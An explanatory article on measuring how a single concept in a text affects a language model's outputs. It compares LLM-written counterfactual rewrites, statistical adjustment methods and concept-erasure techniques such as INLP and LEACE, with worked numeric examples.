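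In another example, a surgeon sees a clear fracture of the femur on a scan and schedules an operation. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to have him recommend physiotherapy instead. It wrote that "the bone remained intact" and described inflamed soft tissue, for which physiotherapy makes sense. But the surgeon's decision can't heal the bone, so in the answer that Raghavan and colleagues expected, the fracture is still there, and the baffled staff report the matter to the hospital's medical board.

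The second rewrite is the more plausible story, because surgeons who recommend physiotherapy usually have patients without fractures. It is what one would expect to read after learning only that this surgeon recommended physiotherapy. The model has treated the request as an observation instead of an intervention. Keeping the fracture would have made the story odd, so the model changed this cause of the surgeon's recommendation as well.

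Raghavan and colleagues look for five kinds of error:

- The rewrite changes something that doesn't depend on the edited event. Asked to suppose that a steel part had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 also lowered the steel's carbon content.
- It fails to change something that does depend on the event, such as the garnish when a bartender mixes a different cocktail.
- It uses the wrong connecting word. In one rewrite, a server room stayed cool "due to" a record heatwave.
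- A quantity moves in the wrong direction or not at all. If a film is available to stream on the day it opens, its box-office takings should fall.
- It gets an unstated background fact wrong. A woman walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 AM, facing the sun. Llama 3 moved the walk to 6 PM and had her face the setting sun, which should have been behind her.

A rewrite passes only if it avoids every error that applies. The leading models of spring 2026 passed 53.94% of the time on average (GPT-5.4 Pro 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%). Gemma, a much smaller open model from Google, passed 48.5% of the time. Newer models may do better, but their scores don't seem to be available. The first kind of error was common across all the models, while failing to change consequences and choosing the wrong connecting word were generally rarer.

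The scores probably make the rewriters look somewhat worse than they are. Claude Opus 4.7 also served as the judge for the whole benchmark, and Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three human experts on 100 rewrites. It agreed with the majority on 77. In 21 of the other 23, it rejected a rewrite that most of the experts had accepted. The agreement figures imply that the experts accepted 67 rewrites and the judge only 48. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the judge's better knowledge of subjects like chemistry and partly to its stricter view of grammar.

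Some of the official answers are also open to dispute. In one scenario, the narrator hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. The task is to rewrite the scenario so that parking is plentiful. GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise and failed, on the grounds that the ceremony is in the morning and the narrator would have left early anyway. Many readers would think the narrator left early because of the parking. The experts were unanimous on only 65 of the 100 rewrites.

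The requests were also less specific than a careful researcher's would be. All three phrasings that Raghavan and colleagues used are versions of "rewrite the text based on what would have happened if", and none mentions holding the causes fixed. They chose everyday wording to see what models do without special instructions. An instruction to leave the fracture alone would presumably have kept it in the text. But someone would have to think of the fracture first, and nobody will write a separate list of what to preserve for each of thousands of texts.

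This fault is more dangerous than the tidying for anyone measuring a concept's effect. Suppose a hospital's model rates how urgent each case is, and a researcher wants to know whether the surgeon's recommendation influences the rating. If an edit that changes the recommendation from surgery to physiotherapy also removes the fracture from the text, the rating should fall even if the recommendation itself has no influence.

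Rewriting twice may not solve this. If the second rewrite changes physiotherapy back to surgery, the rewriter may also put a fracture back, since surgery on an intact bone would be odd. The fracture then appears and disappears with the recommendation, as the early departure did with the bad lobster, and RATE counts it as part of the effect. Changes made for plausibility depend on the direction of the edit almost by definition, so they tend to violate the theorem's first assumption. RATE handles changes such as spelling corrections much better, because the rewriter makes them in both directions.

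### How much else changes?

Other work from 2026 gives some idea of how much language models change beyond what they are asked to, although none of it isolates single-concept edits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, which the students had revised after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions such as to make only minimal edits or to correct only the grammar.

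Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the drafts and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' figures may include some attempts to follow the expert's comments, which asked for improvements. But such comments can hardly explain one of the printed grammar corrections. A student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the premise, but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer makes sense.

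Abdulhai and colleagues also represented each essay as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The revisions by all three models moved them further, mostly in the same direction. RATE could cancel a drift this uniform, provided that the drift stays the same when the instruction is reversed. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

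Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*) measured unintended change with round trips, in which a model makes an edit and then reverses it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files back into one ledger. A perfect editor would recover the original. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each of 52 kinds of document to score how much of the content survived. After one round trip, the best three models kept between 94% and 97% of the content. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, they had lost about 25% on average.

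Most of the loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten points, and many of the others were nearly perfect. If single-concept edits fail in the same way, a researcher who reads 20 rewrites and finds nothing wrong could easily have missed the few that would distort the average. The stronger models also damaged content more often than they deleted it, and damaged text is harder to notice than missing text.

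These documents are longer and the edits more complicated than in a typical test of a concept, so the percentages don't apply to such tests. But Laban and colleagues also repeated the same round trip ten times, which bears on RATE's stricter condition. GPT-5.4 lost about six points on the first round trip and about six more over the other nine. Most of the change happened early, as RATE needs, but it didn't stop.

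RATE and the round-trip test use the same three texts for different purposes. Laban and colleagues compare the last text with the original to measure how much the rewriter changed permanently. RATE compares the last text with the middle one so that those permanent changes cancel out. Both miss a change that the second edit reverses. For example, a rewriter that removed the fracture and then restored it would get a perfect round-trip score.

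Asking a model to redo an edit until it has the desired effect can make the edit worse. *iFlip* (2026) tests a method that gives a model feedback on its edit and has it try again. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the second says he is outside. The model had to make the second sentence contradict the first, and changing the man to a woman would have been enough. Its first attempt only replaced "outside" with "outdoors". Its second had him "carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", which contradicted the first sentence but kept almost nothing of the scene. After two more rounds, the sentence was much longer and no longer contradicted the first.

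### Who checks the rewriter?

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that whether a rewrite is good enough is a subjective judgement, because no correct version exists to compare it with. They recommend reading the rewrites, which they say is not too difficult in practice. This works well for checking that the target concept changed but, they say, less well for noticing what else did. They also suggest comparing the scores of the originals with those of the second rewrites. The scores should be the same if only the target concept changed, and in one of their datasets they had clearly shifted. But equal scores would not prove that the edits changed nothing else, for the same reason that a perfect round trip doesn't.

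One way to check thousands of rewrites is to have a second model read them. Laban and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5.4 to rate how well a document's meaning had survived, then comparing its ratings with those of their own programs. The rank correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 when the original and rewritten versions were of similar length, so that the model couldn't detect damage from missing text. Model judges tended to be too generous, giving high ratings to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors.

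If anything, the judge in *CoBe* was too strict. People had already listed what should change in each scenario and what should stay the same, so the judge only had to check each item, whereas GPT-5.4 had to find the unwanted changes itself. That probably explains part of the difference, although the texts were also far shorter.

Without such a list, a checker may miss the same errors the rewriter makes. A model that removes the fracture does so because physiotherapy and an intact bone go together in its training texts, and a second model trained on similar texts will rate the result as plausible. Suppose 20 of 100 edits change a cause. A checker that misses a quarter of such errors at random would let five through. A checker with the same associations as the rewriter might pass nearly all 20, and it might also reject some correct edits because a surgeon ignoring a fracture looks like a mistake.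 Filtering would then raise the share of bad edits.

Using a checker from another company may not prevent this. The three models that shifted the student essays in the same direction each came from a different company, and models from several companies made the same kind of error in *CoBe*. Neither result directly measures how often a checker overlooks a rewriter's errors. The comparison with human experts in *CoBe* doesn't either, since all 100 rewrites came from one model, which Raghavan and colleagues don't name.

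A list written by people before the edit is the best protection against changed causes, because it doesn't rely on the checker's sense of what is plausible, but it covers only what those people thought of. In one *CoBe* scenario, a woman reads a novel at an airport while her flight is delayed, and the model is asked to have her watch a film on her laptop instead. The delay is the only fact on the list that has to stay the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote three versions, which add headphones, a wall outlet and a habit of pausing the film for announcements, and the judge rightly passed them all. A model that scores the text might still respond to any of those details. To account for changes that no list mentions, a researcher has to measure the effect of rewriting itself, using a second rewrite or placebo edits that leave the target concept alone.

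## Can statistical adjustment separate concepts without an edit?

A researcher who doesn't trust any rewriter can use statistical adjustment to separate the concepts without editing the texts. In the restaurant example with the extra point (score = 1 + 2F + S + FS, with F for praise of the food and S for praise of the service), the raw difference was 3.3 points. Comparing only reviews that agree about the service, then averaging the differences over all reviews, gives the isolated effect of 2.55 points.

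Statistical *adjustment* means comparing texts that are alike in everything that matters except the concept being studied, then averaging the differences. It is easier with a language model than with human readers because a model receives only the text, so every confounder is somewhere in the text.

But real reviews differ in much more than the service, so the analyst needs a more detailed description of each one. The usual choice is an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the text. The embedding reflects the length, the style and the kind of restaurant, but it also reflects whether the lobster was "excellent" or "inedible". Reviews with the same embedding must therefore say the same thing about the food, so there is no overlap. A less detailed description preserves overlap but misses confounders.

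### How comparable texts run out

Statisticians measure comparability with the *propensity score*, the probability that a text has the target concept given its description. If the description records only whether a review praises the service, reviews that do have a propensity of 0.73 for praising the food, and the others have 0.22, so both groups contain many reviews that praise the food and many that complain about it. Among texts with a propensity of 0.99, only one in a hundred lacks the concept.

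Neubrander and colleagues prove that comparable texts must become rare as the description becomes more revealing. Let R be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve when guessing the concept from the description. For any α between 0 and ½,

share of texts with a propensity between α and 1 − α ≤ R/α

If a text's propensity is e, the best possible guess is wrong with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. If the propensity is between α and 1 − α, that probability is at least α. Texts in this range therefore contribute at least α times their share to R, so their share can't exceed R/α. With R = 0.01 and α = 0.1, at most 10% of the texts have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. With R = 0.001, at most 1% do.

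Nobody can observe R directly, but it can't be higher than the true error rate of any classifier. If a classifier can use an embedding to tell praise of the food from complaints about it 99% of the time, that embedding is a poor basis for adjustment.

A low R is a bad sign only when it is lower than the confounders can explain. In the restaurant example, the best guess from the service alone is that the food was good whenever the service was. This guess is wrong for 25% of reviews, so a description containing only the service would have R = 0.25. Neubrander and colleagues point out that a higher value means the description omits some confounding, and a lower value means it contains the concept itself. With real texts the right value is unknown, and a description could also reach it by accident if it omits one confounder and includes a little information about the concept.

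### Fidelity against overlap

To estimate isolated effects, Lin and colleagues first use a statistical model to predict the outcome for each text with and without the concept, given a description of the rest, and average the differences. They then correct this average using the model's errors on the actual outcomes, giving more weight to errors on texts with unusual combinations, such as praise of the food next to complaints about the waiter. This estimator is *doubly robust*, which means the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right.

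Both parts rely on the description, which always leaves something out. Lin and colleagues measure its quality in two ways. *Fidelity*, written σ², is the average squared error of the predicted outcomes. *Overlap*, written ν², is the average squared weight. Lower is better for both. The bias from whatever the description omits is then limited by

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

C_Y is how much the omitted properties would add to the prediction of the outcome, and C_D is how much they would add to the weights. The analyst has to choose both constants, because they can't be estimated from a description that leaves those properties out.

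Suppose σ = 1, ν = 3 and both constants are 0.3. The bias could be as large as 0.27, so an estimated effect of 0.2 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from −0.07 to 0.47. To be sure the effect is positive, the analyst would have to argue that both constants are below about 0.26.

For an effect averaged over all texts, ν is 3 if every propensity is about 0.13 or 0.87. If a more detailed description pushed the propensities to 0.01 and 0.99, ν would rise to about 10, and the bound would be more than three times as large unless the new description also improved the predictions or left less out. A language model that always gives the same output for the same text is the extreme case. The full text predicts its output perfectly, so σ is zero, but the propensities are all 0 or 1 and the weights are infinite.

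Lin and colleagues tested the trade-off on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, which depended on ten categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category while adjusting for two to nine of the others. Adjusting for more categories improved the predictions more than it worsened overlap, and the estimates moved closer to the true effect. This was an easy case because the nine other categories included everything else that affected the votes.

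Their second, harder test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, and compared the estimates with a clinical trial's result. With every description they used, the 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. The MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap. Shrinking it to 200 numbers improved the overlap and moved the estimate into the trial's range.

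Lin and colleagues also tested how sensitive their best estimate was to omitted information. They hid the drug names, the body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss", then measured how much explanatory power the description lost. An omission of that size would not have changed the sign of the estimate, but chance still could have, because the interval included zero.

### Keeping only what predicts the outcome

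One approach is to discard the parts of the description that don't help predict the outcome. Gui and Veitch reduce each text to two numbers, the outcomes predicted for it without and with the concept. In the restaurant example, a review with a rude waiter gets 1 and 3, and a review with a friendly waiter gets 2 and 5, regardless of what the review says about the lobster. The pair shows what the service was like but not the food, so the analyst can adjust for the pair and still find reviews to compare. The proof assumes that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and that the concept can't be inferred with certainty from the text once the part that expresses only the concept is ignored.

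In practice, a network has to learn the two numbers from examples. It learns the first from reviews that complain about the food and the second from reviews that praise it. To predict what a review containing "excellent lobster" would score if it complained about the food, the network has to extrapolate, and no example corrects it if the word "excellent" influences the prediction. The two numbers may then still reveal whether the review praises the food or complains about it.

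Gui and Veitch tried the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music with simulated outcomes, where the true effect was either 0 or 1. The average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114 across settings, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for an estimate that used the predictions without weights. But the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time.

Later tests suggest that the overlap problem often remains. When Neubrander and colleagues applied the method to Amazon reviews of health products, typically only 2% to 6% of the texts had an estimated propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. This makes one of Gui and Veitch's findings harder to trust. They estimated that politeness makes complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 20 percentage points more likely to get a reply within 15 days. In the unadjusted data, polite complaints were 4 points less likely to get one.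 The adjusted figure may be right, but it depends on a 24-point correction by a method whose intervals were too narrow even in simulations.

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the idea by having an open language model, Llama 3, write the texts or repeat existing ones word for word, and recording the internal state from which the model produced each text. With the randomness switched off, that state determines the text, so it contains all the confounders. They also train a summary of the state to predict the outcome alone, and calculate propensities from that summary afterwards. Gui and Veitch's network instead learns to predict the outcome and the concept together, which makes it more likely to retain the concept.

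The method depends on an assumption that Imai and Nakamura call *separability*, which means that the concept and the other features that affect the outcome must not determine each other. In their example about voters' opinions of political candidates, it must be possible to imagine a candidate's biography with and without military service while everything else that affects those opinions stays the same. This comes close to assuming that a clean edit exists, although nobody has to write it.

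They simulated outcomes for 4,000 generated biographies. When the concept was military service and the confounders were sentiment and a topic about politics and education, their 95% intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. In another simulation, the concept and the main confounder were two topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator", and every method did badly, including theirs. Many of their propensities were close to zero, though, so an analyst would at least have had a sign of the problem.

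Imai and Nakamura also analysed 5,291 real ratings of congressional candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimated that military service adds 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Gui and Veitch's method gave 45.7 points, and using its outcome predictions without weights gave −4.3. Its propensities were all below 0.01 or above 0.99. The estimate of 4.9 points is much more plausible than 45.7, but nobody knows the true effect. Imai and Nakamura suggest also having a person or a language model change only the concept in each text and asking new readers to rate the results, but this check requires the edit that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

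### Removing what reveals the concept

Neubrander and colleagues instead delete the words that define the concept before computing the description. If "loved" and "hated" define a review's sentiment, they delete both words. They prove that this *masking* preserves overlap if, among texts with the same confounders, the remaining words carry no information about the concept. Any propensity computed from the remaining words is then an average of the propensities that the confounders alone would give. In the restaurant example, it would be between 0.22 and 0.73.

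The lobster review shows how the condition can fail. After the word "excellent" is removed, the second order still implies that the food was good. If the analyst counts the second order as a confounder, the confounders nearly determine whether the food was good, so there was little overlap to preserve. If the analyst doesn't count it, the masked text still reveals the concept. The guarantee also covers only overlap, so a masked description with perfect overlap can still miss confounders.

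In their first simulation, Neubrander and colleagues generated texts from a *topic model*, which treats a text as a mixture of topics and ignores the order of the words. The true effect was 0.5. They estimated it by weighting the texts by their propensities, with three different descriptions:

| Description used for adjustment | Bias | Propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | – |
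| All topics | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| Topics after masking | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| All topics, with the concept erased | 0.110 | 0.02% |

Adjusting for all the topics barely helped, because almost no comparable texts remained. Predicting the outcomes instead of weighting the texts reduced the bias to 0.019, even when adjusting for all the topics. The simulated outcome was linear, so the predictions could extrapolate to combinations that never occurred. Masking cut the remaining bias by about half.

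The last row used LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear classifier could use to predict the concept. It produced nearly perfect overlap but exactly the same bias as no adjustment. Confounders are related to the concept by definition, so erasing everything that predicts the concept erases them too. In the restaurant example, the service predicts the food, so a description in which nothing predicts the food can't contain the service, and the comparison goes back to the raw 3.3 points.

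The guarantee from masking no longer holds when a language model produces the description. Deleting words would garble the sentences, so Neubrander and colleagues replace each word on the list with a blank. The blanks can reveal the concept, for instance if polite texts contain words on the list and rude ones don't. The researchers therefore train the model on the masked texts, add a penalty for propensities near 0 or 1, and compute the final estimate from the original texts.

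On the Amazon reviews, this left 87% to 98% of the texts with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. With a yes-or-no outcome and strong confounding, the bias fell from 0.235 to 0.100, so more than two fifths of it remained. The test was also favourable to masking. Neubrander and colleagues kept only reviews whose sentiment words were all positive or all negative, and they took the confounders from the masked text, so masking could not have hidden any of them.

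### Removing the concept after steering

Feldman and colleagues also remove the concept from embeddings, but they first generate texts in which they deliberately vary it. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits a language model's internal state into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. *Steering* adds one feature's direction to that state while the model writes. They had three fairly small models respond to council speeches, political advertisements and Reddit comments, with each feature set to 25 different strengths.

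In one of their examples, they use a feature for insults to steer a model's reply to a resident who asks the city council to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the reply strongly supports the ban. At a moderate strength it is still polite but raises objections, and at a high strength it ridicules the resident. The steering changes the reply's position as well as its tone, so a reader's reaction would reflect both.

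To account for such side effects, Feldman and colleagues compare the 20% of texts in which the feature is strongest with the 20% in which it is weakest. They predict each number in a text's embedding from the text's group, subtract the prediction, and adjust for what remains. In their simulations, where the true average effect was 5, adjusting for the full embeddings gave an average error of about 4. Adjusting for the remainders reduced it to 1.2–1.6, depending on the model. For features that responded weakly to steering, the average error was below 0.5 for two of the models and 379 for the third.

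Subtracting everything that the concept predicts is more defensible with steering than it was in the topic simulation, where a similar erasure failed. Every original text contributes responses to both groups, so the subject of the original can't be a confounder. However, the side effects of steering can still confound the comparison. If insulting replies also tend to oppose the ban, the subtraction removes the average difference in position between the groups, and the analyst can no longer adjust for it.

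The simulations could not have exposed this problem. Feldman and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the embeddings after the subtraction, so nothing the subtraction removed could affect the outcomes. Their theorem does allow for bias of up to 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other properties of the texts still differ between the groups after adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to those properties. The leaf-blower replies suggest that δ is not always small.

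### Asking which change matters most

Wibisono and Wang avoid part of the dilemma by searching for a feature instead of choosing a concept in advance. Among the features that a writer could change, they look for the one with the largest influence on the outcome. For example, an instructor who wants more students can make a course description less formal, but can't change the subject from Bayesian statistics to organic chemistry.

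The search has two steps. A model first predicts enrolment from the content of the description and facts such as the subject and the meeting time. The second step looks for a feature score f that is high where enrolment exceeded the prediction and low where it fell short, by maximising the average of

f × (actual enrolment − predicted enrolment)

The score has to stay between a small number ε and 1 − ε, so the comparison has overlap by construction. Suppose that half the descriptions of a certain kind of course score 0.9 for formality and the other half score 0.1. Formal descriptions then make up 90% of the more formal version of the collection and 10% of the less formal version. Both versions contain only descriptions that somebody wrote, and no description counts for more than 1.8 times its usual weight. If formality reduces a course's enrollment by ten students, average enrollment differs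 by eight between the two versions, because their shares of formal descriptions differ by 80 percentage points rather than 100.

However, this approach makes a lack of comparable texts harder to notice. If every description of a certain kind of course is equally formal, the two versions are identical for those courses and the difference is zero, whereas an ordinary weighted estimate would become very unstable. An effect near zero can therefore mean either that formality doesn't matter or that it hardly varies.

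In a test on online comments, Wibisono and Wang made the simulated outcome depend only on formality. On the objective above, the feature they found scored 1.4 on new comments, out of a possible 2.0 for a perfect split by formality. The best split by topic scored 0.24, because people write both formally and informally about the same topics.

Restricting the search to changeable features requires a representation that separates style from content, which proved difficult to build. Two existing representations of style still made it possible to predict whether a simple artificial review was about food or drink, with 97% and 96% accuracy. Wibisono and Wang trained their own representation, which reduced the accuracy to 52%, about the same as guessing. But on 20,000 news headlines, their method mostly learned the grammatical structure of the sentences and missed the headline writer's broader choices.

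An auditor interested in one named concept can skip the search and choose f directly. For example, f could be the share of readers who would think a job applicant is a woman. The comparison would still mix gender with any related details, such as hobbies or a career break, that the description of the remaining text missed.

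## Can a concept be changed inside the model instead?

Before a language model produces any output, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called its internal *representation* of the text. Everything the model does afterwards depends on these numbers. If nobody can write a version of the lobster review that differs only in the food, a researcher could leave the review alone and change the numbers that encode the food. This would avoid the other changes a rewriter might make, such as correcting the spelling or having the diners leave early.

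In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues proposed changing a concept inside the model instead of in the text. They argued that people can swap adjectives by hand but would struggle to rewrite a clinical note in another writing style, and that the language models of the time could rarely produce realistic counterfactual texts. Today's models write fluently, so the case for internal edits now depends on whether they are more precise than rewriting the text.

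Most internal edits use *concept erasure*, which removes the information about a concept from the representation. Erasing the concept of food is different from making the food bad, so even a perfect erasure would only measure something like the effect of not mentioning the food. In the toy example from *CEBaB*, that effect was half the effect of bad food.

### Training a model to forget

*CausaLM* creates a second copy of BERT that has forgotten the target concept. To measure the effect of the food while controlling for the service, a researcher would take four steps:

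1. Continue training the copy on BERT's original tasks, such as guessing hidden words, so that it still represents language well.
2. Attach a small classifier that tries to read the food from the representation. The classifier learns to succeed, and the copy learns to make it fail.
3. Attach another small classifier for the service, which is the *control concept*. This time the copy learns to help the classifier, so it keeps the information.
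4. Train one rating model on the copy and another on the original BERT, and compare their predictions.

In the first three steps, the copy learns to minimise

L(language) + L(service) − λ × L(food)

Each L measures the errors on one task. The minus sign rewards the copy when the food classifier makes errors, and λ sets the size of the reward.

If the original model gives a review's three possible ratings probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect for that review is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The calculation ignores the direction of each change, so accidental differences between the two trained models make the estimated effect larger instead of cancelling out across reviews.

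The copy may still contain information about the food, or it may have lost other information too. The second and third steps can also conflict. In the restaurant example, someone who knows only whether the service was good can correctly guess whether the food was good 75% of the time. If the copy keeps the information about service, the food classifier can do equally well, so its accuracy can't fall to 50%.

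Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can fail to tell a representation that still contains the concept from one that doesn't. When they used this kind of training on tweets to remove the writer's gender or race, the final model relied on the concept about as much as before. They trained the model to forget the concept and do the main task at the same time. *CausaLM* finishes the forgetting first, so its results might be better.

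### Removing a direction

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and edits its representations. Each representation is a list of hundreds of numbers, which INLP treats as a point in a space with that many dimensions. INLP trains a *probe*, here a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers, to find the direction that separates good food from bad. It then moves all the points to the same position along that direction. It trains a new probe on the result and repeats, ideally until no linear classifier can detect the concept.

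Even if the researcher knows the right direction, removing it can damage other concepts. Suppose the space has two dimensions, praise of the food points along (1, 0), and praise of the service points 60 degrees away, along (0.5, 0.87). Removing the food direction sets the first number to zero, which leaves (0, 0.87) for the service and shortens it from 1 to sin 60°, or about 0.87. If a later part of the model measures the service along the original direction, the result is 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75, instead of 1. If the two directions were at right angles, removing the food direction would leave the service direction unchanged.

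In practice the researcher doesn't know the direction, and Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe can find the wrong one even under ideal conditions. Take four reviews with these made-up values for food and service:

| Review | Food | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Good food | 1 | 1 |
| Good food | 3 | −1 |
| Bad food | −1 | −1 |
| Bad food | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only food classifies all four reviews correctly, and the closest reviews are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights food and service equally also classifies all four correctly, but its closest reviews are 1.41 away. Training that maximizes this distance therefore chooses the second probe, even though including service doesn't improve accuracy. If INLP removes that probe's direction, only the difference between food and service remains, so a rating model that used to respond only to service now responds to food as well.

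Kumar and colleagues tested for this with classifiers that did not use the concept, so a correct removal would have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". After INLP was applied, this classifier did no better than random guessing whenever the concept and the correct answer were correlated. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

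Stopping INLP early can make the classifier depend more on the concept. In an artificial dataset where the concept and the answer agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after a few rounds of INLP. At that point, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. These results undermine *amnesic probing*, which treats a drop in accuracy after erasure as evidence that the model was using the concept.

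### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, doesn't need a probe. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept exactly when the average representation differs between values of the concept. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. It rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the rescaling.

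LEACE removes much less than INLP does. To remove the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, LEACE eliminated 17 dimensions. INLP eliminated 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and, strictly, only the data used to fit LEACE. For example, if good food always has the value −1 or 1, equally often, and bad food always has the value 0, both averages are zero, so LEACE removes nothing. But a rule that checks whether the value is zero still distinguishes good food from bad every time.

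Equal averages also don't mean that the food alone has been removed. In the restaurant example, half of the reviews praise the food, 80% of those also praise the service, and 30% of the others do. Suppose the representation consists of one value for food (F) and one for service (S), and the model's rule is score = 1 + 2F + S. LEACE then changes the values as follows:

| The review praises | F, S before | Score before | F, S after | Score after |
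|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and service | 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5, 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Food only | 1, 0 | 3 | 0.5, −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Service only | 0, 1 | 2 | 0.5, 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | 2.25 |

The average service value is now 0.55 whether or not a review praises the food, as the guarantee requires. But LEACE achieved this by changing the service values. Among reviews with the same service, those that praise the food used to score two points more than the others and now score half a point less. The erasure therefore shifted the comparison by 2.5 points, which is the raw difference between the two groups of reviews, not the isolated effect of 2 points.

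The food also remains visible to anyone who knows the service. Among the reviews with good service, the remaining value is 0.75 if the food was good and 1.25 if it was bad. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when two concepts are correlated. Suppose an erasure makes the averages for good and bad food equal within each level of service. Let m₁ be the average for reviews with good service and m₀ the average for reviews with bad service. For the overall averages to be equal too, we need

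0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ = 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀

This holds only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear classifier can find the service either.

He and colleagues propose erasing the concept separately within each level of the other one. In the restaurant example, that would leave the service values unchanged, so anyone who knows the service could still guess the food from it. They tested both versions on images, not text. In all four image models they tested on photographs of celebrities, the erased attribute was still detectable within levels of the other attribute after ordinary LEACE. Their version requires labels for the second concept, as statistical adjustment does, so concepts that nobody has labelled can still get mixed in.

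Belrose and colleagues' experiment with biographies may show the same problem in text. They erased gender from BERT's representations, then used those representations to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of how unequally the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the measure rose to 0.158. Erasure makes the average representations of all men and all women equal, but those of male and female nurses, for example, can still differ.

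The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. For the smallest LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. SAL's increase is about two and a half times as large, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the excess to damage to other useful information. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. This control is similar to a placebo edit, but it doesn't measure how much of LEACE's effect comes from concepts correlated with part of speech.

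### Does the removed part contain only the concept?

Measuring such damage requires separating the concept from everything that merely predicts it. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a language in which "go" appears only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Because the choice of verb is then a clue to grammatical number, removing every clue to number would mean removing the verb. They therefore break the correlation by combining the concept part of one representation with the remainder of another, and measure how much information each part gives the model about the next word.

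They applied this test to the directions that LEACE finds for the number of English verbs, the gender of French adjectives, and the four aspects in *CEBaB*. For the restaurant reviews, they added a prompt such as "The food was" and examined how the model would continue. The averages over all the concepts and models were:

| Question | Average (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|
| How much of the concept's information did the removal eliminate? | 0.64 |
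| How much of it does the removed part contain by itself? | 0.50 |
| How free is the removed part of other information? | 0.77 |
| How much of the other information survives in the remainder? | 0.83 |

On average, a single removed direction therefore contained almost a quarter as much information about the next word's other properties as the full representation did. The method worked best for English verbs, where almost all the other information remained.

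Guerner and colleagues also set the concept to a chosen value instead of erasing it. For English verbs, both models then chose the form matching that value almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct form. The same procedure failed for French gender, which Guerner and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the French model.

### Moving Paris to Asia

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether researchers can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others. They give Llama 2 a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of". Then they replace the numbers inside the model thought to encode the continent with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". If they make the same replacement in a prompt about the language people speak in Paris, it should still answer "French".

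The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its score is the average of two percentages, which are how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same:

| Method | Things not used in training | Prompts not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
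| Probe trained against an eraser | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Search for a part that changes the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Search for a part that changes the target and preserves the rest | 60.1 | 65.6 |

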